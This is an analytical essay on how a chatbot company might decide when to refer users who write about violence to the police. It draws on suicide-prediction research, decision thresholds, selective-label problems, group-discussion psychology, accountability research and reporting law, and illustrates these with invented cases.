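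Nobody knows how many flagged users will become attackers. If the rate were 200 per million instead of 20, the positive predictive value would be about 1.8%, and at 2 per million it would be about 0.02%.

### How likely is likely enough?

A 0.18% chance of an attack isn't automatically too low to justify a referral. Let p be the probability that a user will attack, B the net benefit of a warranted referral, and C the harm of a needless one. Referring the user has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)C. The company should therefore refer when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

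p > C / (B + C)

If B is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If B is 100 times C, it is 1/101, or about 1%. The people named by the invented method fall between these two thresholds. At the higher value of B, referring all of them brings a benefit of 18,000C at a cost of 10,000C, so the company should do it. At the lower value, the benefit is 1,800C for the same cost, so the company should refer none of them.

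Two managers could therefore agree on every fact about these users and still give opposite orders. A more accurate instrument would leave fewer users in the disputed range, but people would still have to decide how many needless police visits are acceptable to stop one attack.

B should be set below the full value of preventing an attack, since the police may visit a dangerous person and leave without stopping the attack. If stopping an attack is worth 10,000 needless visits, but only one warranted referral in ten stops one, B is about 1,000C. B may also fall as referrals increase, because police who received thousands of mistaken reports would probably take less care over each. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes a similar danger in hospitals, where frequent false positives can cause "alarm fatigue".

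The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a company's referral threshold how it weighs the two errors. A company that refers only users who are more likely than not to attack treats a needless police visit and a missed warranted referral as equally bad. A company with a 10% threshold treats the missed referral as nine times worse. OpenAI attaches no probability to its test of "imminent and credible" risk, so outsiders can't work out what ratio it implies, and two reviewers could apply the test with very different ratios in mind.

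### What happened when hospitals tried to predict suicide

Suicide prediction is the closest parallel that researchers have tested on a large scale. Suicide is rare, missing a case has terrible consequences, and health systems have records on millions of patients.

Franklin and colleagues (2017), in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, combined 365 studies from 50 years of research, with 3,428 estimates of how well risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved in that time. However, few of the studies had combined several factors, and a score gets most of its predictive power from combining them. Franklin and colleagues recommended that researchers turn to machine learning.

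Models that combined many factors ranked patients much better, but most of the people they picked out still didn't die by suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies of more than 14 million people. Most had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, yet for most the positive predictive value for suicide death was 1% or less. According to SPRC's summary of the review, *Suicide Prediction Modeling*, many of the studies used patients already at higher risk. The figure would probably be even lower among ordinary patients.

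One of the best-known suicide prediction models ranks risk well, yet very few of the patients it ranks highest die by suicide. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reports an AUC of 0.861 for suicide deaths after mental health visits. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the deaths, but only 0.26% of the patients in that group died by suicide within 90 days.

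Belsher and colleagues concluded that such models weren't ready for clinical use. In the main reply, *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) asked how accurate a model has to be to justify a particular response. They simulated US patients and counted a programme as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained. A safety plan with a few follow-up phone calls, costing $96 a patient, required a positive predictive value of 0.07% for suicide death, and a course of therapy costing $1,088 required about 0.15%.

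These thresholds behave much as the formula predicts. When Ross and colleagues assumed that the calls reduced risk by half as much, the required value doubled to 0.14%. When they halved or doubled the suicide rate, the required value barely changed. The base rate affects whether a method can reach the threshold, but the threshold depends on the response's effect and cost. Doctors already accept low thresholds for other conditions. US guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

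Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, argue against using these algorithms to decide who gets treatment. They reviewed 53 studies and found likelihood ratios of 6.5 to 9.9, far below the 5,600 in the example above. With a ratio of 10, the positive predictive value would be 17% in a group where 2% of people die by suicide within a year, but only 0.1% in the general population. They also object that a cut-off high enough to ration treatment misses most of the people who need it. In the studies that followed patients over time, models rated more than half of those who later harmed or killed themselves as low risk. They recommend that hospitals instead assess the needs of everyone who comes in after self-harm and offer them effective care.

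Ross and colleagues compare prediction with usual care, while Spittal and colleagues compare it with helping everyone in a high-risk group. If a response is cheap and harmless enough to give to everyone, Spittal and colleagues have the better argument. A chatbot company could show crisis-line details to every user who writes about wanting to kill people, without any prediction. But it can't refer all of those users to the police, so for referrals it needs the kind of calculation Ross and colleagues made. It can't use their 0.07% figure, though, because a needless visit by armed officers does far more harm than a needless phone call from a clinic.

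Other researchers defend some of the models. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, identified five that performed well on new data, but found that nobody had tested 92% of the 167 published models on people outside the original study. One model that did well, OxMIS, estimates the risk of suicide among people with severe mental illness. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic simulation in which English health services saved money and slightly improved patients' health by using a 1% risk as the cut-off for extra care. A company could at least state its cut-off and calculate the consequences before using it.

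### Ten attackers are too few to test a tool

Suppose a company learns that ten flagged users went on to attack someone, and that its method had picked out nine of them. The method's estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Another method that picked out seven of the ten would have an interval of about 35% to 93%, so the company couldn't tell which method was better.

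With 90 out of 100 attackers caught, the interval would narrow to about 82% to 95%. But at 20 attackers per million flagged accounts, a company would need five million flagged accounts to test on 100 attackers. It would also have to learn about every attack and match each attacker to an account. By then it would probably have replaced both the chatbot and the system that flagged the accounts. Suicide researchers have far more data. Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed external tests that included a median of 806 people with the outcome, and still judged most studies in the field too small.

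A company can know fairly precisely how many harmless users a method would escalate, even if it has only a vague idea of how many attackers the method would catch. Almost every flagged user is harmless, so a method that escalates 1% of flagged users has a specificity of about 99%, which the company can calculate quickly.

A company can also make a weak method look good by testing it on the wrong mix of cases. Suppose it tests the invented method on 50 attackers from news reports and 50 ordinary users. The method would pick out 45 of the attackers and probably at most one of the ordinary users, for a positive predictive value of about 99%. On the company's real queue, the figure would still be 0.18%. Spittal and colleagues criticise some suicide studies for this design.

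### The decision hides the outcome

A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains it with bail. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a student, while helping a company that made small loans. When the software recommended rejecting a borrower whom a loan officer had approved, the company could check repayment records to see which was right. It had no such records when the software recommended approving someone the officer had rejected, because it had made no loan.

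For a chatbot company, a dismissal is like an approved loan and a referral is like a rejected one. The company can therefore find evidence that it should have referred more people, but will rarely find evidence that it should have referred fewer. If it learns only from this evidence, it will tend to loosen its criteria for referral over time, whether or not it should.

Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial solution that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Roughly, they take the defendants whom lenient judges released and have an algorithm pick the riskiest ones to jail until its release rate matches that of stricter judges. They then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judges do. A company could do something similar by assigning cases to reviewers at random, but it would need to measure an outcome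 far more common than an attack.

D'Amour also explains newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on randomised trials in which some decision-makers get help from software and others don't. Such a trial can show which group makes better decisions even though some outcomes stay hidden, but not exactly how well the software would do alone. For example, if staff referred 200 users and the software would have dismissed 150 of them, the data would be compatible with anything from none to all of those 150 being dangerous, so researchers can only put limits on the software's performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise offers only limits when people base their decisions on facts the software doesn't have.

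More precise answers usually require every kind of case to have some chance of getting either decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this assumption "rarely reasonable". If reviewers refer every user who names a victim, a weapon and a date, the company will never learn what such users do when left alone, and it would be indefensible to dismiss a few of them to find out.

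A follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), suggests using experts' decisions in place of the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. In simulations modelled on a child-abuse hotline, this worked better than the alternatives except in the method's known failure case. With chatbot referrals, reviewers may agree because they share a mistake, and software trained on their decisions would repeat it.

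### What a company could still learn

The most practical outcome to study in place of attacks is the near miss, such as a user who turns out to have bought a weapon or followed the person he threatened. This works only if the signs that predict near misses also predict attacks. In suicide research, the signs that predict attempts do seem to predict deaths. Patients in Simon and colleagues' top group were about 20 times as likely to attempt suicide as to die by it, and the models predicted the two outcomes about equally well. Nobody has shown the same for violence by chatbot users, and people who send frightening messages may differ a good deal from those who attack without sending any.

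The police could supply some of this information if companies asked the same few questions after every referral, such as whether officers found a weapon or any preparations. If officers found preparations in 10 of 200 cases, the rate would be 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 9%, which is precise enough to be useful. But companies would have these facts only for the users they referred, not for those they missed.

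To look for missed cases, a company could have investigators examine a random sample of dismissed accounts. This wouldn't find attackers, because in the invented example a sample of 1,000 dismissed accounts would contain an average of 0.002. Finding none would rule out only a rate above about 3 in 1,000, or nearly 3,000 attackers among all the dismissed accounts. The sample could find near misses, though. If investigators thought that reviewers should have escalated 5 of the 1,000, there would probably be between 1,600 and 11,500 similar cases among the rest, and the company would know it had a problem.

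It makes sense to investigate more cases at the start, when the company learns the most from each one. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* supports this in a simple mathematical setting, where the best policy is to accept cases liberally at first to see their outcomes, then become stricter as results come in.

Companies could also pool their data. If five companies each knew of ten attackers and had caught nine of them, the interval for their combined sensitivity would be about 78% to 97%, provided they all used the same method. Pooling might also reveal users who spread their activity across several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and describes an influence operator who used more than one AI model. There is a precedent for sharing data in child protection. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has joined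 Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange signals about sexual exploitation.

Sharing signals about violence would be riskier, since most of the people flagged would be innocent and a false suspicion could follow them from one company to the next. Companies could test a tool by sharing only item ratings and outcomes, without names or messages. This would better protect privacy, but they couldn't tell whether two accounts belonged to the same person, so the data would be less useful for spotting someone who moves between services.

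### Responses short of a referral

The threshold formula compares a referral with doing nothing, but a company has other options, such as having an investigator read the whole account. Take the valuation under which a warranted referral is worth 1,000 and a needless one is worth −1. Suppose that reading a harmless user's account is worth −0.05, because it uses staff time and intrudes on the user's privacy, and that reading a dangerous user's account is worth 800, because the investigator will usually refer the case in time.

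For a user with a 0.18% chance of attacking, an immediate referral has an expected value of about 0.8 and an investigation about 1.4. So even under the valuation that seemed to justify 10,000 referrals, the company should investigate first. With these figures, investigating is better than doing nothing when the probability is above about 0.006%, and an immediate referral is better than investigating only above about 0.47%. The figures would change if the user had written that the attack was tonight, because an investigation that finishes tomorrow would be worth very little.

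A mild response that hardly ever stops an attack may do too little good to justify even minor drawbacks. Ross and colleagues' threshold likewise rose when they assumed the phone calls worked less well. A warning may also teach a dangerous user to hide his plans. OpenAI already uses graded responses for people who look for child abuse material in ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America, it shows them a warning, removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours while keeping specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Someone struggling with an urge may respond to such an interruption, but it seems less likely to stop a person who has decided to attack a school.

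Other measures don't require anyone to identify the dangerous user. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent. Many harmless teenagers lose access to this information, but the loss to each is small.

In the school timetable case, Ruth and Daniel disagreed about how much more common such messages are among future attackers than among other flagged users. Suppose Ruth thinks they are 100 times as common and Daniel thinks 10 times. Starting from 20 attackers per million, Ruth would put the user's chance of attacking at about 0.2% and Daniel at about 0.02%. If they could only refer or dismiss, with a referral threshold of 0.1%, Ruth would refer the user and Daniel would not. But both estimates are well inside the range where an investigation is the best choice, so they can send the case to an investigator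 without settling their disagreement.

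## What group discussion does to a judgment

If an investigator looks into the school timetable case and finds nothing decisive, the company will probably hold a meeting. Some grave cases seem to lead to one, since about a dozen OpenAI staff reportedly debated the Tumbler Ridge account. A meeting can bring together facts that no single reviewer has, but it can also make people more certain without telling them anything new.

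### More extreme after talking

In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published a study in which French students rated their opinions of Charles de Gaulle and of Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. The students answered alone, then discussed each statement in small groups until they agreed on a rating. *Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports that the average view of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, while that of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The shift lasted when the students answered alone again. This is group polarisation, which Brauer et al. (1995) describe as people's tendency to become more extreme in their attitudes when they discuss an issue with others who hold similar opinions.

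Lamm and colleagues also review a 1970 experiment in which Myers and Bishop grouped people with similar racial attitudes. After discussion, the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups grew from 4.0 to 6.4 points on a scale from −9 to +9. Something similar could happen at a company with one review team of former police officers and another of people who have moderated role-play for years. Each team might leave its meeting more confident in the view it started with.

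A group's average can also become more extreme even when most members haven't changed their minds. Suppose four people rate a statement at +5, +2, +1 and −2, for an average of 1.5. If only the dissenter moves, from −2 to 0, the average rises to 2. Lamm and colleagues think this explains much of the effect, because a dissenter hears more arguments for the majority's side and feels pressure to agree. A company that kept only the final rating would see a more confident group, even though only the dissenter had moved.

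*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) is the largest test of discussion in a setting like this one. It studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Jurors first decided alone how much a company should pay in punitive damages, then deliberated. The juries' awards were systematically higher than their median member's first figure, and less predictable. When people instead rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

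Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, lists the same increase in size and variability among the main findings of a research programme of about twenty experiments. However, Exxon partly funded this research, and the US Supreme Court declined to rely on it for that reason in a 2008 case about damages against Exxon.

A choice between dismissing, banning and referring a user is more like the severity scale than a dollar award, because it has an upper limit. Discussion might therefore make reviewers more likely to dismiss cases that look mild and more likely to refer cases that look grave, without raising the total number of referrals. Sunstein and colleagues thought the awards rose because arguments for a high award were more persuasive than arguments for a low one. Arguments for referral, such as "What if he does it?", might have the same advantage in a meeting about a flagged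 user, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Facts that only one person knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. When every student read all of these points, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate.

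In other groups, each student read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Different students had different good points, so each group still had all the information between them. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate, even though Stasser and Titus had warned the students that their colleagues might know things they didn't. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because people can see the best option only when they combine their separate facts.

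Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the chance that it comes up is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that four people know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. In the experiment, 47 groups began with one candidate ahead, and that candidate won in 43 of them.

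Later research has mostly confirmed the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in which groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. In the paper's own experiment, though, 23 of 44 groups solved a hidden profile. Participants knew that one candidate was the best and that every attribute counted equally, which may have encouraged them to review the facts more carefully.

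People can learn the missing facts from a discussion and still choose badly. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information and then a written discussion that contained all the facts. Participants still hardly ever found the best option, because they judged the new facts in light of their first preference. Repetition makes this worse, because people give too much weight to arguments they hear several times, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*. If four reviewers each say that the user mentioned a novel, the only evidence is still the user's word.

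The facts in a threat case also vary more in importance than those in laboratory studies, where a candidate's good points all count about the same. A single message about buying a rifle would get everyone's attention. A hidden profile is most dangerous when no fact is alarming alone and the case becomes worrying only when someone puts several together.

In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that groups that shared more information performed better. Structured discussion increased sharing, but groups whose members differed more from one another shared less, so the people with the most to learn from each other may need the most help sharing what they know. A meeting of investigators, policy staff and lawyers could easily have this problem.

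### Rank and groupthink

People also give more weight to a colleague's view when that colleague outranks them. In 1954 the psychologist E. Paul Torrance published a study of American bomber crews solving problems, including a puzzle about trading a horse. Pilots who had the right answer persuaded their crews more often than gunners who had it, although pilot training doesn't help with the horse puzzle. A company's lawyer may well know more than a junior investigator about whether the company is allowed to disclose a conversation, but the lawyer's seniority isn't evidence about whether the user is dangerous.

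Many people would call all of this "groupthink", a term the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in 1972 with a book about American foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that close-knit groups under stress value agreement so highly that they stop considering alternatives properly, and that they show recognisable symptoms, including self-censorship and pressure on dissenters.

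Dissenters sometimes keep quiet, but the evidence that the symptoms of groupthink form a single syndrome with a common cause is weak. Janis worked mainly from historical cases whose outcomes he knew, so hindsight may have biased his analysis. When Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested the theory on historical accounts in 1992, they found little sign that close-knit groups were more prone to groupthink. Aldag and Fuller concluded in 1993 that research had not supported the full model.

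Familiarity can even help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups look for the culprit in a fictional criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when the clues were divided among members, because they pooled what they knew.

A manager will probably learn more by asking whether anyone withheld a fact or changed a rating after the boss spoke than by asking whether the meeting suffered from groupthink. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened in OpenAI's reported debate, and it would be a mistake to attribute that decision to any of these effects.

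### When discussion improves a judgment

The best evidence for discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), in which an audience of 5,180 people at a public event answered questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They answered alone, discussed some of the questions in groups of five for a minute each, and then answered alone again.

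When Navajas and colleagues averaged four groups' agreed answers, the result had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but pushed the groups further apart, so the groups' errors tended to cancel out when averaged. But one group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers. A company that holds one meeting per case still gets the polarisation, but has no other groups' answers to offset the error. For its hardest cases, it might do better to split twelve people into four panels of three than to put them all in one room.

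Averages of the second private answers were even more accurate overall than averages of the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. Averaging just five second answers, from people in five different groups, was more accurate than averaging the whole audience's first answers. The discussion seems to have caused the improvement, since on questions that people did not discuss, averaging their second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%.

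Reviewers' errors may cancel less well, because they all read the same messages. If each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average error of n reviewers is:

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the judgments of four reviewers halves the error if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, four reviewers reduce the error by only about 21%, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by at most 29%. Reviewers with different backgrounds should help somewhat, as long as they don't all start from the same summary.

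Questions about the Eiffel Tower have known answers, but discussion has also helped people predict the future. In 2014 Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported on a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone or in online teams. Team members shared information and questioned each other's reasoning, but each still entered their own forecast. The teams were more accurate than people working alone, and teams of the best forecasters did better still. But the volunteers regularly learned how their forecasts had turned out, and chatbot reviewers seldom find out whether their judgments were right.

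*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which people judged scientific claims after reading a debate between two AI systems. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% for people judging alone and from 46% to 65% for panels that used weighted voting, in which some votes count for more than others. The gains were similar, so most of the improvement probably came from reading opposing arguments rather than from voting. When language models acted as the judges, no method of combining their judgments significantly improved accuracy, so a panel of AI reviewers may not bring a company the same benefits as a panel of people.

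### Rate, discuss, rate again

These findings suggest a procedure in which each person writes down a rating before hearing anyone else's. The group then discusses the points on which the ratings differ most, everyone rates the case again in private, and someone averages the second ratings or counts the votes.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is an older version of this. Experts answer a question anonymously in writing, a coordinator shares the answers, often with reasons, and the experts answer again. They can change their minds without embarrassment, and nobody knows which comment came from the boss. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Compared with a plain average of separate answers, Delphi groups did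 better in twelve studies, worse in two and the same in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured procedures, so a company needn't insist on anonymity if it would take too long.

Writing down a rating first could make someone harder to persuade, if Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt are right that people judge new facts by their initial preference. The company can reduce this risk by collecting the facts before it asks for ratings. In the mediating assessments protocol, board members likewise go through the evidence before giving an overall opinion.

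Some organisations assign someone to disagree. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups whose members had to act as advocates discussed more facts than unstructured groups, including more that only one member knew. In another experiment, groups with a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups in free discussion but had more personal conflict. A devil's advocate may be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissent led groups to more original solutions than role-played dissent did. If one reviewer sincerely wants to refer a user and another wants to dismiss the case, the company should have those two argue it, and assign a dissenter only when everybody agrees.

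### Three people discuss the school timetable

Suppose the school timetable case goes to an investigator, a policy specialist and a lawyer, who have these invented facts:

| Fact | Who knows it | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentioned the novel unprompted | Everyone | Dismissal |
| The user has never mentioned a weapon | Everyone | Dismissal |
| The account shares a payment card with one banned for threats | Investigator | Referral |
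| The story's attacker has the user's own job and home town | Policy specialist | Referral |
| Police asked the company about the same person last year | Lawyer | Referral |

Each of the three reviewers knows the same two reassuring facts and a different worrying one, so all three lean towards dismissal. They would vote unanimously to dismiss the case, and averaging their private ratings would give the same answer. Yet together they have three worrying facts and only two reassuring ones. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example with the same structure, in which three people would each find a suspect guilty but would acquit him if they pooled their evidence.

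Private ratings can't solve this problem, because a rating contains a person's conclusion but not the facts behind it. So before anyone rates the case, each person should write down any fact the others may not have, and someone should combine these facts in one list. Otherwise the lawyer might not mention the police request, perhaps because it seems confidential. A count of facts is crude, since the police request could matter far more than the home town.

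Suppose the investigator, after reading the full list, privately rates the danger at 8 out of 10, the policy specialist at 5 and the lawyer at 2. If they speak in turn, the later speakers may adjust their ratings to what they have heard. In the table, each later speaker is assumed to state a rating halfway between their private one and the average of those already stated.

| How they give their ratings | Investigator | Policy specialist | Lawyer | Average |
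|---|---|---|---|---|
| In writing, at the same time | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Aloud, investigator first and lawyer last | 8 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Aloud, lawyer first and investigator last | 5.4 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.6 |

If the company refers cases with an average of 6 or more to the police, it refers this user's case only when the investigator speaks first. Real people may adjust less, and a few won't adjust at all. If these three moved only a quarter of the way, the spoken averages would be 5.7 and 4.3, and the company wouldn't refer the case in either speaking order.

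Suppose a director will make the final decision and opens the meeting by saying the case looks like a 3. If the others adjust halfway, in the order investigator, policy specialist, lawyer, the director hears 5.5, 4.6 and 3.2. The average has fallen only from 5.0 to 4.4, but the director never learns that the investigator's private rating was 8. If the director had read the written ratings before speaking, the 8 would have been an obvious thing to ask about. The director could still decide against a referral, perhaps for a good reason, but would know that a colleague was alarmed.

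The way a company combines ratings can also change the result. In the previous section, Ruth put the chance of an attack at 0.2% and Daniel at 0.02%, and the referral threshold was 0.1%. Their ordinary average is 0.11%, just above the threshold. Their geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 0.06%, below it. When estimates are this far apart, the ordinary average gives more weight to the more alarmed person. Either method is defensible, but the company should choose one before the meeting, or people will be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they want.

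A vote avoids this arithmetic but again mixes facts and values, so a company that has already set a threshold should ask for estimates instead. In an urgent case, such as when a user writes that the attack is tonight, the investigator on duty needs the authority to call the police without waiting for a second round of ratings.

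## Who answers for the decision

An investigator who decides whether to call the police may have to defend that choice months later to a manager, a judge or a journalist. People who expect such questions often decide differently, though not always better. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability helps mainly under particular conditions. People think more self-critically if they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to someone who is well informed, whose own view they can't guess, and who cares about how they reached the decision. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

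According to *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), people who must justify their decisions tend to shift towards their audience's view when they know it, while people who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they did. A reviewer who knows that the head of policy dislikes referrals will probably find reasons not to refer. A company should therefore ask for reasons before the decision, and could randomly choose the manager who checks them.

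### Process and results

People can be held accountable for how they decided (process accountability) or only for what happened (outcome accountability). Most early research favoured process accountability, because people who answer only for results tend to become defensive and stick with failing decisions.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss intelligence analysts, who, like misuse reviewers, have to warn of rare disasters on incomplete information. They caution that people who answer for results can learn to game the measure. Managers at the food company Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services. A reviewer whose bonus depended on accuracy could similarly raise their score by choosing easy cases.

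Results are also very weak evidence of how careful one reviewer is. At the invented rate used earlier, 20 attackers per million flagged accounts, someone who reads 10,000 cases a year has an 82% chance of seeing no attackers. If a careful reviewer misses one attacker in five and a careless one misses three in five, about 96% of careful reviewers and 89% of careless ones would miss no attackers in a year.

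The general case against outcome accountability is weaker than it once looked, though. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament, with up to 137 questions, to answer for their accuracy (outcome accountability), their reasoning, or both. Forecasters who answered only for accuracy did better than those who answered only for reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group was better at sharing what they knew. Those who answered for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and better at sharing knowledge than the accuracy group.

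Chang's forecasters could learn from their results because each question had an answer within months. Chatbot reviewers rarely get such answers, so a company has to judge their referrals mostly by the process they followed. It can still hold reviewers accountable for the results it does learn, such as whether an investigator confirmed the facts they recorded. Otherwise, process accountability can lead reviewers to fill in every box just to look thorough.

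### Pressure after a scandal

Tetlock and Mellers point out that unless accountability makes people better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, it can only change which mistakes they make. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and dangerous users average two standard deviations above harmless ones, which gives an AUC of about 0.92. Three equally skilled teams use different cut-offs:

| Team's attitude | Dangerous users referred, out of 100 | Harmless users referred, out of 10,000 |
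|---|---|---|
| Fears a wrongful report | 16 | 13 |
| In between | 50 | 228 |
| Fears a missed attack | 84 | 1,587 |

Moving between rows doesn't make a company's reviewers more skilled. After a missed attack, a company in the middle row may move to the bottom one. It would catch 34 more of every 100 dangerous users, but also send police to 1,359 more of every 10,000 harmless ones. If officers then hurt a harmless user, such as a novelist, the company might move to the top row and miss most of the dangerous users.

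OpenAI's referrals have risen since 2025, which could reflect a move down the table or better detection. A missed attack is far more likely to come to light than a needless referral, so a nervous reviewer will usually escalate. Senior managers may worry more about headlines accusing the company of spying.

A company can resist these swings by setting its cut-off in advance and changing it only after recalculating both kinds of error. It should still take a scandal seriously, since a missed attack can reveal a real flaw.

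### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated the choice between rules and judgment. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares a speed limit of 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at excessive speed. The speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide beforehand what it forbids, while the ban is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive. OpenAI's test of an "imminent and credible" risk is a standard in this sense.

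In Kaplow's analysis, rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply. If a rule takes 2,000 extra hours to write and saves four hours per case, it makes up for the extra hours after 500 cases. A company that seriously considers a few hundred referrals a quarter would reach that number within a year, provided the cases are similar enough for one rule to cover.

Kaplow also warns against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard. A rule can have many conditions, and a lazy court can apply a standard crudely. "Refer anyone who mentions a school" is a bad rule because it is too simple, so its failure is a weak argument against a better rule. However, his analysis assumes that somebody can work out good content for the rule in advance, and there is little evidence on whether that is possible for chatbot users.

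### What a court would see

Suppose the company dismisses the school timetable case, the user attacks the school, and the victims' families sue. If staff only discussed the case, the record may consist of a calendar entry, some chat messages and whatever Ruth and Daniel can recall. Knowing about the attack will affect what they remember. The families' lawyers can question them under oath, but if a company lawyer attended the discussion to give legal advice, the company may try to keep part of it confidential.

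A fixed rule narrows the dispute. Either staff ignored a rule that required a referral, or they followed the rule and the question is whether it was reasonable, which is a question for the people who wrote it. A score works similarly, and an expert can recalculate it if the company has kept the version of the scoring method it used.

Structured judgment leaves the fullest record. Mei's form would include her reasons for rating imminence as low, but a jury would also see the words "serious physical harm: high" on it. Her reasons would help the company if they were good. If a manager overruled her without giving a reason, the form would make that obvious. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer that its staff write less, which would protect it but lead to worse decisions.

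Breaking a company's own rule doesn't usually prove negligence in the United States. Courts often let a jury hear about the breach but don't treat the internal rule as the legal standard, partly because that would penalise companies for setting themselves high standards. Breaking a safety law, however, can establish negligence by itself in many states. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1983 that breaking a statute is only evidence of negligence. A legal duty to report would therefore expose a company to more risk than a promise in its own handbook, especially in American courts.

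### Reporting duties in the United States and Europe

| Law | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law, 18 U.S.C. 2702 | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Company may disclose messages |
| Article 18 of the EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Company must promptly inform the authorities |
| California law on therapists | Patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable victim | Therapist must act, and can avoid liability by warning the victim and the police |

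The US law generally bars communications providers from handing over the content of messages but makes an exception for emergencies. It protects a company that relies on the exception in good faith but never requires a report. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot company counts as such a provider. If it doesn't, this law neither forbids a referral nor protects the company that makes one.

Article 18 is compulsory and has a lower threshold, since suspicion is enough. It applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. A social network clearly qualifies, but it is debatable whether a chatbot service does when the conversation is private.

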